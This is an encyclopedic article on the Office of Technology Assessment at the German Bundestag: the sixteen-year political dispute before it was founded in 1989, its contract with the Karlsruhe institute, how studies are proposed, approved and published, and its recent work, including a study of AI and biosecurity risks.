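# The Office of Technology Assessment at the German Bundestag (TAB): history and structure

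## The sixteen-year dispute over a technology office, 1973 to 1989

The Office of Technology Assessment at the German Bundestag (Büro für Technikfolgen-Abschätzung beim Deutschen Bundestag, TAB) is a small scientific office that advises Germany's federal parliament on the consequences of new technology. The Institute for Technology Assessment and Systems Analysis (ITAS) in Karlsruhe has run it under contract since 1990, and a committee of the Bundestag decides what it studies. Members of the Bundestag argued for sixteen years about whether they needed such an office and who should control it before they voted for one in November 1989.

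Technology assessment (TA) is the systematic study of a technology's possible consequences, good and bad, and of what people could do about them, in order to inform decision-makers. *APuZ* (2014), a journal of Germany's Federal Agency for Civic Education, dates the field to the 1960s, when concern about the environment and scepticism towards technology were growing in the industrial countries. The United States acted first, when Congress authorised an Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1972. The OTA began work in 1974 and closed in 1995, after Congress stopped its funding. It worked for the legislature, and its board had twelve members of Congress, six from each party, so that neither party could run it alone. According to EPTA's *Comparative Table of Parliamentary TA Institutions*, an overview from the network of European parliamentary TA offices, the creation of the OTA set off the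 German debate in 1972 and 1973.

Members of the Bundestag complained that they lacked advice, usually in comparison with the government. In *Technikfolgen-Abschätzung im Deutschen Bundestag*, a history of the dispute, TAB staff member Petermann (1992) found that they compared themselves above all with the research ministry, which had its own experts and channels of information. In a TAB newsletter (2009), the office's director, Armin Grunwald, named other motives too. Members hoped to regain public trust by taking a more active part in disputes over technology, and they wanted to keep a closer check on the government. Grunwald quoted Heinz Riesenhuber, a Christian Democrat who became research minister in 1982, as saying in 1977 that parliament should be able to take a position "from its own knowledge".

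### The motion of 1973

On 16 April 1973 the Christian Democrats (CDU/CSU) moved to create an "Office for the Assessment of Technological Developments at the German Bundestag" (printed paper 7/468, one of the Bundestag's numbered official documents). They were then in opposition to a coalition of the Social Democrats (SPD) and the liberal Free Democrats (FDP). The motion came before the full house late in the sitting on Friday, 18 May, and the minutes of the Bundestag's *34. Sitzung* (1973) contain most of the arguments that members repeated until 1989.

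Lenzer, who spoke for the CDU/CSU, defined technology assessment as an integrated and systematic process of estimating all the effects of a new technology, positive or negative, direct or indirect, on every area of society. He presented it as an extension of familiar methods such as cost-benefit analysis. He argued that parliament needed an office because it was "relatively powerless" against the executive with its huge apparatus. The Bundestag approved billions for research every year, he said, without ever discussing the details or the need for particular projects. Public hearings gave a poor picture because the invited experts were often unwilling to criticise a project, and the Scientific Service, the Bundestag's own research staff, could help only occasionally and on single points. Lenzer had in mind a director with a small staff, a limited advisory body, and project groups that would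 dissolve when their work was done. A board drawn equally from coalition and opposition would supervise them.

Nobody in the debate disputed the complaint. Kern, for the SPD, agreed that government and industry knew more than parliament did, and Hoffie, for the FDP, spoke of a general feeling of impotence, but both rejected the proposed office. Kern called it highly technocratic because it would judge political matters by technical constraints, and he said parliament could not hand its responsibility for deciding on goals to another institution. (Lenzer called out that nobody was doing that.) Kern also doubted that the office's work was possible. He said the science ministry had commissioned several expert reports in the previous electoral term on how to assess technological developments, and the reports had concluded that known planning methods could not reliably capture complex systems.

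Hoffie was more worried about cost and delay. He feared that studies might take years and hold up companies' decisions, turning "technology assessment" into technology *arrestment*, a general brake on development. He understood that the Americans were planning for at least a hundred qualified staff, and he preferred the British Programmes Analysis Unit, whose temporary working groups had already published about 25 reports. The research minister, Horst Ehmke of the SPD, welcomed parliament's interest, offered to share his ministry's studies, and warned against simply copying an institution from a presidential system of government. The Bundestag then sent the motion to committee without a dissenting vote.

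### Motions that changed sides

The CDU/CSU tried again in 1975, proposing a commission of six Bundestag members, again split equally between the two sides, and six non-voting experts. In November 1977 it asked for a "forecasting and assessment capacity" (printed paper 8/1241). The parliamentary groups (the parties' members in the Bundestag) came closest to agreement in June 1978, when they adopted a joint motion for a working group on technology assessment attached to the president of the Bundestag, with its own budget line of DM 1 million. The groups would have received 40 per cent of the money, in equal shares. Petermann, whose appendix is the fullest list of these proposals, counts this plan among those that failed.

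In July 1981 the CDU/CSU reduced its request to a steering group of members from the research and budget committees, which would follow technical trends, prepare scientific material for decisions and work out alternatives (printed paper 9/701). The SPD, still in government, rejected this in the budget committee. Its spokesman on the research committee offered a smaller ad hoc working group, supported by one official from the Bundestag administration. In early September 1982 the SPD suggested that the committee hold a yearly discussion with outside experts.

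On 1 October 1982 the Bundestag replaced the Social Democratic chancellor, Helmut Schmidt, with Helmut Kohl of the CDU, who governed with the FDP. On 20 October the SPD, now in opposition, moved in the research committee to accept the CDU/CSU motion of 1981 after all, but the CDU/CSU no longer wanted it. In December all the groups agreed to ask the Scientific Service for suggestions on how parliament might get better advice, without committing themselves to any action.

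The proposals that followed differed widely in scale. In December 1983 the SPD asked for a subcommittee with three staff on loan from the national research centres. In June 1984 the Greens, who had entered the Bundestag the year before, asked for a subcommittee with funds equal to 5 per cent of all the federal government's development programmes, as well as a foundation for technology assessment. On the same day the FDP proposed a commission of Bundestag members and experts with four or five temporary staff. By October the research committee had instead settled on a study commission (*Enquete-Kommission*), a temporary body of members and outside experts that examines a broad question and reports to the Bundestag.

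### A unanimous model that nobody adopted

Even the study commission began with two rival motions, a joint one from the CDU/CSU, the FDP and the Greens and another from the SPD. The research committee merged them. Its recommendation, printed as Bundestag *Drucksache 10/2937*, records a unanimous vote and states that the committee had not discussed costs. The Bundestag set up the commission on 14 March 1985. Besides the question of organisation, the commission had to examine specific technologies, including expert systems, which are computer programs that apply stored specialist knowledge to a problem.

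In July 1986 the commission proposed a permanent institution (printed paper 10/5844). Its members, who came from all parties, were again unanimous. As Petermann describes the model, a new steering commission of members and experts would choose the topics and set each study's scope and guiding questions. A scientific unit inside the Bundestag, with 15 permanent and 15 temporary staff, would contract out most of the research, supervise it, do a limited amount itself and put the results into a form that parliament could use. An advisory board of members and representatives of the public would accompany the work on each main topic. After a start-up phase the institution would cost DM 10 million a year, ten times the budget of the 1978 plan.

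Business associations attacked the proposal as soon as its outlines were known, and spoke of a "bureaucratic surveillance state". They objected particularly to the seats for outsiders on the steering commission, which they saw as the beginning of "societal co-determination". The term alluded to the German law that gives employees seats on company boards, and the associations feared that organised interests would gain a similar say over technology. Writers who sided with them added that assessments would lead to state intervention in markets, political control of research and an "information monopoly" in parliament. The trade unions thought that the proposal was too small and that it allowed neither comprehensive assessment nor any real power to shape technology.

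Parliament hardly reacted at first. The committees that dealt with the model then rejected it, although speakers said that the Bundestag needed technology assessment. Petermann sums up the objections as "not like this" and "not now". The research committee first took up the report in October 1989, more than three years after its publication.

### Three models and a vote

The Bundestag elected in 1987 appointed a second study commission and told it to take account of the criticism and find another form of organisation. The commission could not agree, and its final report of May 1989 (printed paper 11/4606) contained three models, which TAB's *History of TA in the German Bundestag* sets out along party lines.

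| | CDU/CSU and FDP | SPD | Greens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who steers | The existing research committee, with "technology assessment" added to its name | A new committee for parliamentary technology advice | A foundation under members of the Bundestag and outside experts |
| Who does the science | An institution outside parliament, on commission and with a high degree of independence | A unit of about 15 staff inside the Bundestag | The foundation, with an institute to accompany the studies and prepare them for parliament; a permanent unit in the Bundestag awards it the work |
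| Role of outsiders and the public | Marginal | A board of trustees, which the Bundestag appoints, supports the committee and the unit | The foundation's general assembly elects its leadership |

The SPD's proposal was closest to the 1986 model, but with half the staff. The Greens wanted the work to be done mainly outside parliament, with experts sharing in its direction. The coalition's model was the only one that required no new political body. In Petermann's reading, it also removed everything that had caused offence in 1986: only members of parliament would direct the work, the scientists would stay outside the Bundestag's administration, and public participation, which both commissions had stressed, was only mentioned.

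By then the government no longer treated technology assessment as a threat. In April 1989 the research ministry, in a written answer to questions from the Greens, called it an essential contribution to a socially and environmentally acceptable use of technology (Bundestag, *Praxis und Perspektiven der Technologiefolgen-Abschätzung und -Bewertung*, 1989). On 16 November 1989, a week after the Berlin Wall opened, the CDU/CSU and FDP used their majority to pass their model. In the same sitting, Kohl, the former chancellor Willy Brandt and the mayor of West Berlin spoke in a long debate that included emergency aid for Poland (Bundestag, agenda of the *176. Sitzung*, 1989).

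The research committee had given its reasons three weeks earlier in printed paper 11/5489, from which TAB quotes at length. The committee wrote that technical progress was a condition of prosperity and of solving global problems, but that new technologies could also have unintended and unwanted effects. Parliament should help to use the opportunities and reduce the risks, and political debate should "reduce irrational attitudes" and strengthen trust. The committee considered study commissions, hearings and the Scientific Service to have proved their worth, but because technology was changing faster, it said, parliament needed more information and a source of advice that it could use continuously. The quoted passage does not mention control of the government, which had been half of Lenzer's case in 1973, and by 1989 his party had been in government for seven years.

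According to TAB's German history page, all the parliamentary groups hoped that they had now found a suitable form, despite their differences. That description is generous, since the coalition won the vote alone. Petermann noted soon afterwards that the groups still had quite different expectations of the new office, and in some cases fears. The committee gained one senior post. A supplement to the Bundestag's rules of procedure gave the arrangement its legal basis, and in August 1990 the Karlsruhe Nuclear Research Centre signed the contract to run the office.

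### Why it took so long

Petermann considers three explanations. One is that in sixteen years nobody produced an acceptable proposal. Members always gave this reason, but he does not believe it. He argues that political will could have overcome the flaws in any of the models, but that the will was missing. He points out that people objected with "no bureaucracy" even to a plan to hire four or five scientists. Members also kept claiming that technology assessment served only the opposition, long after most proposals had given the majority control of the steering body. Under majority rule, if anyone could misuse such an office, it would be the majority. He concludes that objections to the form of organisation were usually diversions.

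Petermann gives more weight to the place of parliament in the German system. A body that commissions technology assessments has to want to shape decisions itself. The Bundestag's consent was necessary, but its members had too little time and too few staff to work out policy, and they relied on the expertise of ministries and large associations. Many were content with that role. An instrument for control and for leading debate did not suit such a parliament, and he thinks this explains at least part of the failure.

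Petermann more tentatively offers one other probable reason for the reserve of individual members. Working closely with scientists takes time and a change of habits, and politicians may see it as a rival claim to power. It also makes problems look more complicated, which doesn't help much in daily business. He describes the subject as marginal in politics, with no pressure from the press or party leaders. In every electoral term, members travelled to Washington to learn about the OTA as if none of their predecessors had been there.

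Petermann worked at TAB, so he had a reason to blame its late founding on parliament's lack of will rather than on the idea of technology assessment. TAB's own history repeats his chronology in much the same words, so it can't independently confirm his account. The older parliamentary documents are more useful, and they support him on several points. Lenzer was already denying in the first debate that the office would be "an instrument of the opposition". Kern, Hoffie and Ehmke all said then that an American institution might not fit a parliament whose majority supports the government. The best evidence for Petermann's view comes from 1982. The SPD and the CDU/CSU swapped positions on an unchanged text within weeks of the CDU/CSU replacing the SPD in government, so the wording can hardly have been the obstacle.

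Petermann is too dismissive of the early doubts. In May 1973 the OTA had neither a director nor a staff, and it was reasonable to doubt whether anyone could do this kind of research. Even Ehmke, who wanted better forecasting, said that the methods were in their infancy. Hoffie was picturing an office of a hundred people, not the four or five of 1984. The way the dispute ended also fits poorly with the claim that organisation was a pretext. Petermann says that the decisive change was the coalition leaders' willingness to settle the matter, but he also suspects that business dropped its resistance because the new model kept outsiders off the steering body and the scientists out of the Bundestag.

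## The contract with Karlsruhe and the way studies are commissioned, from 1990

In November 1989 the Bundestag voted to hire a scientific institution but did not name one. Its research committee put the task out to tender and proposed the Karlsruhe Nuclear Research Centre, which signed a contract on 29 August 1990 for a three-year trial. This account comes from the research committee's review of the office's first twelve years (Bundestag 2002). The members who wrote the review were also in charge of steering TAB, so its praise needs discounting, but it describes the procedure in more detail than TAB's own pages do.

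The centre's Department for Applied Systems Analysis (AFAS), which became ITAS in 1995, set up the office in Bonn. TAB must be based where the Bundestag sits, and it later moved to Berlin. Herbert Paschen was TAB's first head, and Armin Grunwald succeeded him in January 2002. The data handbook of the Bundestag (2025) dates TAB's first two reports, on the proposed space transport system Sänger and on groundwater protection, to April 1991.

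The office began with six scientists and DM 4 million a year. Both the staff and the budget were far below what the study commission had proposed in 1986. Half the money covered staff and running costs, and the other half paid for expert reports commissioned from outside scientists. By 2002 the office had nine scientists besides its head, but its budget was still the same (€2,045,000). Critics thought the new office too small to be effective, and TAB's activity report at the end of the trial, *Tätigkeitsbericht für die Zeit vom 1.7.1992 bis 31.8.1993* (1993), mentions the charge that its size was "subcritical".

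The parliamentary groups were nevertheless satisfied. The SPD, which had not supported the model in 1989, moved jointly with the CDU/CSU and FDP to continue the work. On 4 March 1993 the Bundestag ended the trial and established a permanent advisory service (printed paper 12/4193). The research centre's own newsletter reported a unanimous vote (Kernforschungszentrum Karlsruhe 1993).

After the decision of 1993, the operator still worked under fixed-term contracts. The Bundestag extended Karlsruhe's contract by five years, and in August 1998 the two sides signed another five-year contract. Petermann (2000), in *Zehn Jahre Büro für Technikfolgen-Abschätzung beim Deutschen Bundestag*, dates the second extension to 1997, perhaps because it was decided that year. The committee's review mentions no competition for either extension. For the period from August 2003, the committee advertised the contract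 in the national media and invited five applicants to present their plans on 15 May 2002. Four weeks later it chose Karlsruhe again, with the Fraunhofer Institute for Systems and Innovation Research (ISI) as a new partner.

ISI already knew TAB, which had published the results of three ISI reports on technical trends in 1991 and 1992. In their joint bid, the two institutes offered to widen TAB's work. "Future reports" would identify technologies likely to need parliament's attention in the medium or long term, "policy benchmarking" would compare how different countries dealt with a problem, and "innovation reports" would examine fast-moving, contentious fields with little data. TAB had mostly studied what other committees and the parliamentary groups asked for. The institutes suggested that, with the future reports, the research committee could now put topics on the political agenda itself.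 According to TAB's *About us*, the cooperation lasted until August 2013, when other partners took ISI's place.

### Section 56a

The Bundestag added section 56a to its Rules of Procedure on 31 October 1990, two months after the contract. The section has three sentences in two paragraphs.

The first sentence makes the research committee responsible for initiating technology assessments and for preparing and evaluating them for the Bundestag. Other committees can request a study, but only the research committee can order one. Under the second sentence, the committee "can" (*kann*) commission institutions outside the Bundestag to do the scientific work. This is the basis for the contract with Karlsruhe, though the Rules don't require an outside operator. The third sentence, which forms the second paragraph, requires the committee to draw up principles for the studies and use them as the starting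 point for each decision.

The section doesn't mention TAB, a budget or a rule of consensus. The committee itself decided who may propose a study and how it accepts a finished report. It set this out in procedural rules, which it drew up under the section's third sentence and supplemented with internal agreements.

New Rules of Procedure replaced the 1980 version on 1 November 2025. The Bundesgesetzblatt (Federal Law Gazette) published the official text as *Bekanntmachung der Neufassung der Geschäftsordnung des Deutschen Bundestages* (2025). Section 56a keeps its number and its 1990 wording, except that the committee is now called the Committee on Research, Technology, Space and Technology Assessment. The Bundestag adopts these Rules itself and could delete the section without passing a law. The "permanent" service of 1993 therefore depends on the continued goodwill of the parliamentary groups.

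### Who controls what

The research committee proposes an operator, and the president of the Bundestag signs a public-law contract with that operator on behalf of the Federal Republic. The committee also requests the money for technology assessment in parliament's part of the federal budget and approves TAB's annual financial plan. It decides what the office studies and accepts or refuses the results.

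The operator, now the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT), employs the staff and appoints the head. EPTA and TAB both say in English that KIT appoints the head "in consultation with" the committee. The Bundestag's review uses a stronger German term, *im Einvernehmen*, which means that the committee must agree and can therefore block a candidate.

The head alone selects the staff. He is responsible for the scientific results and presents them to the Bundestag, and neither KIT nor parliament may give him or his staff instructions on the content of their work. These rules protect how TAB carries out a study, but the committee still chooses the studies and controls their funding. TAB is also less separate from its operator in practice than the rules suggest, since both Paschen and Grunwald headed the Karlsruhe institute as well.

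The committee's review gives two reasons for keeping the office outside the Bundestag's administration. TAB would have unrestricted access to the knowledge and scientists of an experienced research institute, and it would be independent of the administration's personnel procedures, so that parties could not influence who worked there. The Bundestag's handbook also cites administrative flexibility. In 1992, when the office was new, Petermann offered a less flattering but compatible explanation. He thought the Bundestag had kept science at "an appropriate distance" and avoided reorganising its own administration, which the 1986 model would probably have required.

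### From a proposal to a decision

Any committee or parliamentary group may propose a study, alone or with others. Individual members may not, because the Bundestag wants more than one person to stand behind an expensive project and follow it to the end. Study commissions are also excluded, since they have their own scientific staff. A proposal must explain its political relevance, its aims and the main points for investigation. Proposals that a committee has agreed with all the parliamentary groups take priority. According to the Bundestag's review, it is often hard to interest members of other groups in a study that only one group has requested.

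TAB then checks whether anyone has already done the research or is doing it, and writes a short comment on whether the topic deserves a study and what the study should focus on. The head says whether the office has enough staff, money and time. TAB can't reject a proposal, though a discouraging comment gives the politicians a good reason to reject it.

The proposal then goes to the TA rapporteur group, which has one member from each parliamentary group and meets under the chair of the research committee. Petermann described these meetings in the office's newsletter, TAB-Brief (*20 Jahre TAB*, 2009). The rapporteurs and TAB first draw up a rough list of priorities. For the proposals near the top, TAB writes a full plan covering the questions, method, cost, staff and timetable. The rapporteurs can change, postpone or drop the plan, and many proposals go no further because demand has long exceeded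 what the office can do. Petermann says the discussions are sometimes emotional, particularly on subjects such as nuclear energy or genetic tests on embryos, where the members' positions affect which questions they consider important. He had written in 2000 that the interests of majority and opposition shape the choice of questions whether or not anyone admits it.

The group decides by consensus. In 2002 the committee described this as something that the rapporteurs aimed for and had so far achieved; the handbook states it flatly as the way the group takes its decisions. In effect, any parliamentary group can block a study, however few members it has. Through working practice, the rule restored much of the parity between coalition and opposition that the CDU/CSU had sought in 1973. It even goes further, because one small group can hold out against all the others. (Whether it also makes the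 advice impartial is a separate question.)

Following the rule takes a lot of time, and the rapporteurs had little. Between January 1990 and December 2001 they met 88 times, usually once a month for about an hour, after committee meetings that often ran late. They had no extra staff for the task. Members repeatedly discussed replacing the group with a subcommittee, but the idea always failed because it would not have won the necessary two-thirds majority in the research committee.

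Once the rapporteurs agree on a plan, they submit it to the research committee, which makes the formal decision and can still reject it. The committee also settles the budget and timetable with TAB's head.

### Expert reports and workshops

After the committee's decision, TAB becomes responsible for the research. The project team reads the literature, talks to scientists and finds out where they disagree. It usually proposes expert reports on the central questions. In 2002 a typical project involved six to twelve outside experts, and TAB was running ten to fifteen projects at once.

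To hire the experts, TAB writes a specification, publishes it on the internet, asks selected institutions for offers where necessary, and chooses among the offers mainly by scientific competence but also by price. On disputed subjects it may commission parallel reports, or a second report that comments on the first, to bring in conflicting views. It then has to justify its choice and the price to the TA rapporteurs, who decide whether to award the contract. The Bundestag's legal office signs the contract, and the secretariat of the research committee releases the money after TAB has confirmed that the expert has delivered.

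The rapporteurs had received more than 300 such proposals by 2002, and often had to examine several long offers at short notice. Their power over these contracts is the main exception to TAB's freedom during a project. They may not instruct TAB's scientists, but they can refuse to pay for an outside scientist whom TAB wants to consult. This power covers half of the budget.

TAB presents interim results at workshops and expert discussions, to which it invites members of the Bundestag, scientists and sometimes representatives of interest groups. Few members came to the workshops. A committee that has requested a study usually appoints its own rapporteurs to follow it. Through these contacts, members can change a project considerably by asking for additional questions or a different emphasis. The members from the various parliamentary groups who are following the project have to agree on the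 change before TAB can commission more expert reports. According to the review, such requests caused some of the long delays, for example in a study of ways to relieve the transport network. Other causes it lists include new scientific developments and the small jobs that parliament gave TAB on top of its agreed programme.

### Draft, acceptance and debate

TAB writes the final report itself, drawing on the expert reports. The final report sets out the state of knowledge, the opportunities and risks, and the policy options open to parliament. Where necessary, TAB sends a draft to the experts for comment. The TA rapporteurs and any rapporteurs appointed by the requesting committee then read the report before it goes to print.

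The rule against instructions is hardest to uphold at this stage. According to the committee's review, TAB incorporates the rapporteurs' comments and suggestions into the report. TAB's head remains responsible for the science, so nobody can order him to change a finding. But the rapporteurs must approve the report before it goes to the research committee, so their suggestions carry more weight than an ordinary reader's.

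The committee accepts the report after consulting those who asked for it. It checks whether TAB has covered the agreed points and whether the results and policy options are usable for the committees' work. It does not have to agree with the conclusions. Petermann acknowledges in TAB-Brief that members have sometimes criticised a report's methods, evidence or conclusions, but says that the groups accept such disagreements in the end and that controversial reports are published too. Petermann was on TAB's staff and had an interest in saying so.

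The research committee decides separately, on the rapporteurs' recommendation, whether to publish a report as a printed paper, which can then enter the Bundestag's formal business. The research committee submits the report and suggests which committees should discuss it, and the full house may hold a first debate when it refers the report to them. One committee takes the lead, and the others send it their opinions. The lead committee then either recommends a decision, on which the full house votes, or "takes note" of the report, which ends the matter. By the end of 2009 the research committee had put 72 reports into this process, and the Bundestag had finished with 62 of them.

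No one can alter TAB's text at this stage, but the majority can block action on it. The 2002 review describes several cases in which all the parliamentary groups praised a report when they accepted it, but the lead committee then voted down the recommendation that the opposition had drafted from it. An election can have a similar effect, because the members who asked for a study may have left the Bundestag by the time TAB delivers it.

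## New partners and a wider range of publications, 2013 to 2026

In September 2013 the Karlsruhe institute began a new five-year contract, and three partners replaced Fraunhofer ISI: the Helmholtz Centre for Environmental Research (UFZ), the Institute for Futures Studies and Technology Assessment (IZT), and VDI/VDE Innovation + Technik, a Berlin company that takes part through its Institute for Innovation and Technology (iit). UFZ left when the contract ended in August 2018, and the other two have stayed. Only KIT has a contract with the Bundestag, and TAB's budget covers the payments to the partners.

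According to TAB, the iit staff work mainly on horizon scanning, the regular search for early-stage scientific and technical developments. IZT has written studies on digital subjects and introduced methods for involving citizens and interest groups. It announced a "Stakeholder Panel", a permanent forum for exchange between the public and experts, on its project page *Technology Assessment at the German Bundestag*. Since 2023, IZT has also had a large part in TAB's new work on the weaknesses of critical infrastructure.

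The research committee has awarded the contract to Karlsruhe twice more, unanimously each time. It chose KIT on 6 June 2018, after advertising the contract and hearing the applicants, and again on 21 June 2023, after what TAB (2023) called a multi-stage process with strong competition. Neither TAB nor KIT named the other 2023 bidders. The present contract ends on 31 August 2028, when Karlsruhe will have run the office for 38 years.

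Armin Grunwald has headed TAB since 2002. In June 2023 it had ten researchers and about €2.6 million a year, including the partners' share and the money for expert reports, according to KIT's press release on the award, *Technology Assessment* (2023). KIT (2018) had given the same two figures, so the budget did not grow between 2018 and 2023, although prices rose sharply. It was about a quarter larger than in 2002. Some of the increase probably came in 2016, when Grunwald publicly welcomed better funding, though the passage that quotes him in KIT (2016) gives no amount. For the new contract, KIT promised more foresight, new methods and more public communication.

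The deputy head, Christoph Revermann, has since retired, and the economist Christine Milchram joined in May 2024. In February 2025 Johanna Mehler, a data scientist from the Karlsruhe institute, began helping TAB test generative AI in its own research. TAB published guidelines for using such tools the same year.

### What the office publishes

TAB began with long reports and a newsletter and has added shorter formats since 2013. The table combines the first issues listed in the Bundestag's handbook with the current formats that TAB (2026) describes in its activity report for 2024 and 2025. A dash means that neither source gives a usual length.

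| Publication | Purpose | Who triggers it | Usual length | Main readers | First issue and status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAB working report | Full results and policy options of a study | Committees and parliamentary groups propose, the research committee decides | About 200 pages or more | Bundestag committees | April 1991; continues |
| Monitoring and innovation reports | Follow a field over time, or examine one that is changing fast | As for working reports | – | Bundestag committees | Monitoring 1991, innovation reports after 2003; no recent report under either label |
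| Background paper (*Hintergrundpapier*) | Supporting material, such as an expert report or workshop results | Usually a study in progress | – | Specialists | April 1993; No. 26 in 2023 |
| Discussion paper | Methods of TA, public opinion, media coverage | Usually TAB | – | Specialists | October 1991; no issue listed after April 2010 |
| Short study (*Kurzstudie*), now TA-Kompakt | Faster answer to a narrower question | As for working reports | Shorter than a working report | Bundestag committees | 2019, as TA-Kompakt January 2025; continues |
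| Short topic profile (*Themenkurzprofil*) | First overview of a new development | TAB, through horizon scanning | About 10 pages | Research committee, public | May 2016; continues |
| Foresight report | Trends and risks in one infrastructure system | TAB, under a plan that the TA rapporteurs approve | – | TA rapporteurs, other members | June 2024; continues |
| Resilience dossier | Scenarios and policy options for one weak point | TA rapporteurs choose the topic | – | Members, general public | Autumn 2025; continues |
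| TAB-Sensor | Surveys of how people use and judge a technology | TAB, often alongside a study | – | Members, general public | August 2018; no issue listed after January 2022 |
| TAB-Fokus | Summary of a report, in German and English | Completion of a report | 4 pages | Politicians, general public | December 2013; continues |
| TAB-Brief | News of the programme and interim results | TAB | – | Anyone following TAB's work | April 1991; still appearing in 2024 |

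A full working report probably runs to more than 200 pages, since the five reports TAB published in 2023 totalled 1,000 pages and two of them were short studies.

TAB published monitoring and innovation reports as working reports with a label, never in a series of their own. One example is a 2021 monitoring report on editing the human genome. TAB still lists both types of report as areas of work, but in 2024 and 2025 it completed only full TA projects and short studies.

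TAB's working reports had reached No. 217 by August 2026, but not all of them are studies. For years the series also included TAB's annual activity reports, and in the 1990s it included digests of foreign work, such as a 1994 review of seven studies by the American OTA.

### The move to shorter studies

A full study can take longer than an electoral term. The handbook lists a project on artificial intelligence in education as unfinished in March 2022, and TAB was still working on it at the end of 2025. Meanwhile, OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and schools and universities had to deal with it immediately.

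In early February 2023, without waiting for the larger project, the research committee gave TAB two months to examine ChatGPT and similar systems, with particular attention to education. TAB published the result as background paper No. 26, and the committee discussed it publicly with outside experts on 26 April. Grunwald and his colleague Arnold Sauter wrote in TAB's review of the year that the study's success was a further reason to offer short studies on urgent subjects, under the name TA-Kompakt.

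TAB began a short study on nuclear fusion in December 2023 and expected to finish it by March 2024, but did not publish it until January 2025, as the first issue of the TA-Kompakt series. TAB concluded that fusion had no prospect of making a relevant contribution to Germany's energy transition and climate targets.

The Bundestag now orders more short studies than full projects. In 2024 and 2025 TAB completed eight full projects and six short studies. The committees and parliamentary groups made about 50 proposals for the 2026/27 work programme, which the research committee approved on 24 June 2026. According to TAB, the committee chose three full projects and nine short studies, for completion by the end of 2027. Short studies allow a small staff to take on more of the proposals, but TAB describes the format as reduced in both scope and depth.

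### From an early signal to a study

The scanning at iit suggests topics that nobody in parliament has requested. TAB says it began in 2013, while the Bundestag gives the year as 2014. The first publications were longer papers, including one on innovation through cloud services in May 2014. The first ten topic profiles followed two years later.

According to TAB's review of 2023, its team discussed 36 short sketches of possible topics that year and picked ten for their relevance to public debate and the possible need for legislation. Each became a profile that introduces the development, describes its technical and economic state, explains why it might matter politically, and suggests questions for closer study. The profiles are for the research committee, which has no obligation to act on them.

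In May 2019, Sonja Kind and Marc Bovenschulte published one of these profiles, the ten-page No. 26, which presented e-voting as a possible alternative to traditional elections. A profile does not itself start a study, so the subject still had to go through the usual selection in parliament. By March 2022 it was on TAB's list of current projects. In *E-voting*, Ehrenberg-Silies, Busch-Heizmann and Lüddecke (2023) examined how voting over the internet works in Estonia, Switzerland and Norway, and what it requires in law, infrastructure and society. They found that only 14 countries used it in elections and that half of those were not democracies. The study, published four years after the profile, ends with scenarios for Germany.

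Ehrenberg-Silies is the deputy head of iit's team for TAB, so the institute that had raised the subject also led the study. This makes sense given its expertise, but it gives a partner some interest in recommending further work. The Bundestag limits this problem because it controls which studies are done.

TAB has also followed profiles with studies on other subjects. It published a profile on software for legal advice in 2017 and a study in 2019, then a profile on sustainable cooling in 2021 and a study in 2023. Its profile on deepfakes, which are convincing fake recordings made with AI, appeared in May 2019, but the study didn't follow until March 2026. The order of publication doesn't prove that a profile led to a study, because members also learn about new subjects from the press. TAB published a profile on AI dialogue systems in February 2022, nine months before the release of ChatGPT,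 but the committee ordered its urgent study only after ChatGPT had become famous.

Not all the topic profiles concern early signals. Recent ones cover the future of libraries and the repair of Germany's bridges, which are well-known problems with some new technical answers. TAB created the format to bring subjects to parliament, but now also uses it to respond briefly to parliament's own requests. In the 2026/27 programme, six topics that came out of the parliamentary selection but did not become studies will become topic profiles.

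### Foresight reports and resilience dossiers

Since autumn 2023 TAB has also looked for weak points in systems that the country depends on. In the first step, called the resilience radar, it examines three infrastructure systems each year and publishes a foresight report on each. The 2024 reports covered energy, agriculture and food, and transport. The 2025 reports covered education and research, health, and water, and the 2026 reports cover waste, finance and insurance, and government and public administration. The TA rapporteurs have approved a plan up to 2028 that also includes space and "green infrastructure".

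TAB and outside experts group the trends that could change a system, assess the risks that could spread through it, and look for earlier decisions that now make change difficult. Each report, such as *Infrastruktursystem Staat und Verwaltung* (2026) on government, ends with three topics for closer examination. The TA rapporteurs choose one topic from the year's three reports for a resilience check. Experts assess the present situation, identify the main vulnerabilities and develop scenarios up to 2050, from which TAB derives policy options for a resilience dossier.

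The first dossier, in autumn 2025, covered water management in agriculture. It recommended combining efficient irrigation, new farming methods and closed production systems, and changing the rules for water-saving technology. For the second dossier, the newly elected rapporteurs chose a topic from the 2025 reports, cybersecurity in research. TAB published this dossier on 15 September 2026.

This procedure gives TAB more influence over the agenda than an ordinary study does. The rapporteurs choose from nine topics that TAB and its experts have drawn up, whereas an ordinary study starts with a request from parliament. The advantage is that TAB can begin work on a problem before any committee has noticed it, which was the argument for "future reports" in the 2002 bid.

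### Biotechnology, AI and biological weapons

On 8 July 2026, TAB publicly discussed with members of parliament its study of the security risks that arise when biotechnology and AI are combined. The study also had to examine how research, regulation and international cooperation could help to prevent the spread of biological weapons. It came about by the normal route, a request from parliament. The defence committee had proposed it, according to the Bundestag's notice of the event, *Fachgespräch Technikfolgenabschätzung* (2026). TAB lists it among the full projects that parliament commissioned in 2024 and 2025, and it was probably one of twelve topics that the TA rapporteurs had selected by July 2024.

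TAB presented its results at the July meeting, where members of the Bundestag and outside experts discussed them. It announced the publication of the full text, working report No. 217, on 13 August. People could not read the report until about five weeks after the public discussion, which made it harder for anyone outside the room to check the results.

TAB's *AI and biotechnology* reviews the scientific debate and the available evidence, and sets out options for policy and regulation. The debate is mainly about whether AI could help non-state groups, or individuals without specialist knowledge, to develop biological weapons. TAB concluded that nobody can reliably assess how the situation will change. It therefore considers continuous monitoring essential, as it explains in its four-page summary, *Biotechnology and artificial intelligence*.

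That conclusion is hard to act on through single studies. TAB can't decide to repeat a study every year, and the programme that the research committee had approved two weeks before the meeting contains no follow-up. The programme's closest subjects are AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, and research with both civilian and military uses, which TAB will examine for its value to defence and competitiveness. The Bundestag could revive monitoring reports, which were meant for fields like this one.

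### The labour-market discussion of November 2026

The Bundestag also lists an expert discussion on the effects of AI on the labour market, dated 6 November 2026, among the research committee's events on technology assessment (Bundestag's *Fachgespräch* (2026)). TAB had written a study for the July meeting, but there is no sign that it wrote one for this discussion. TAB's *News* (2026), which covers publications up to 10 November, lists nothing on the subject, and none of the studies still running at the end of 2025 was about it. The labour market is also not among the subjects of the twelve new studies that TAB announced for its 2026/27 programme.

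TAB has worked on related questions, including how digitalisation changes occupations (2017) and the effects of hybrid work (2025), and its staff may have contributed to the discussion. But the research committee's name and remit include technology assessment, so the committee can hold a discussion under that heading without a TAB report.

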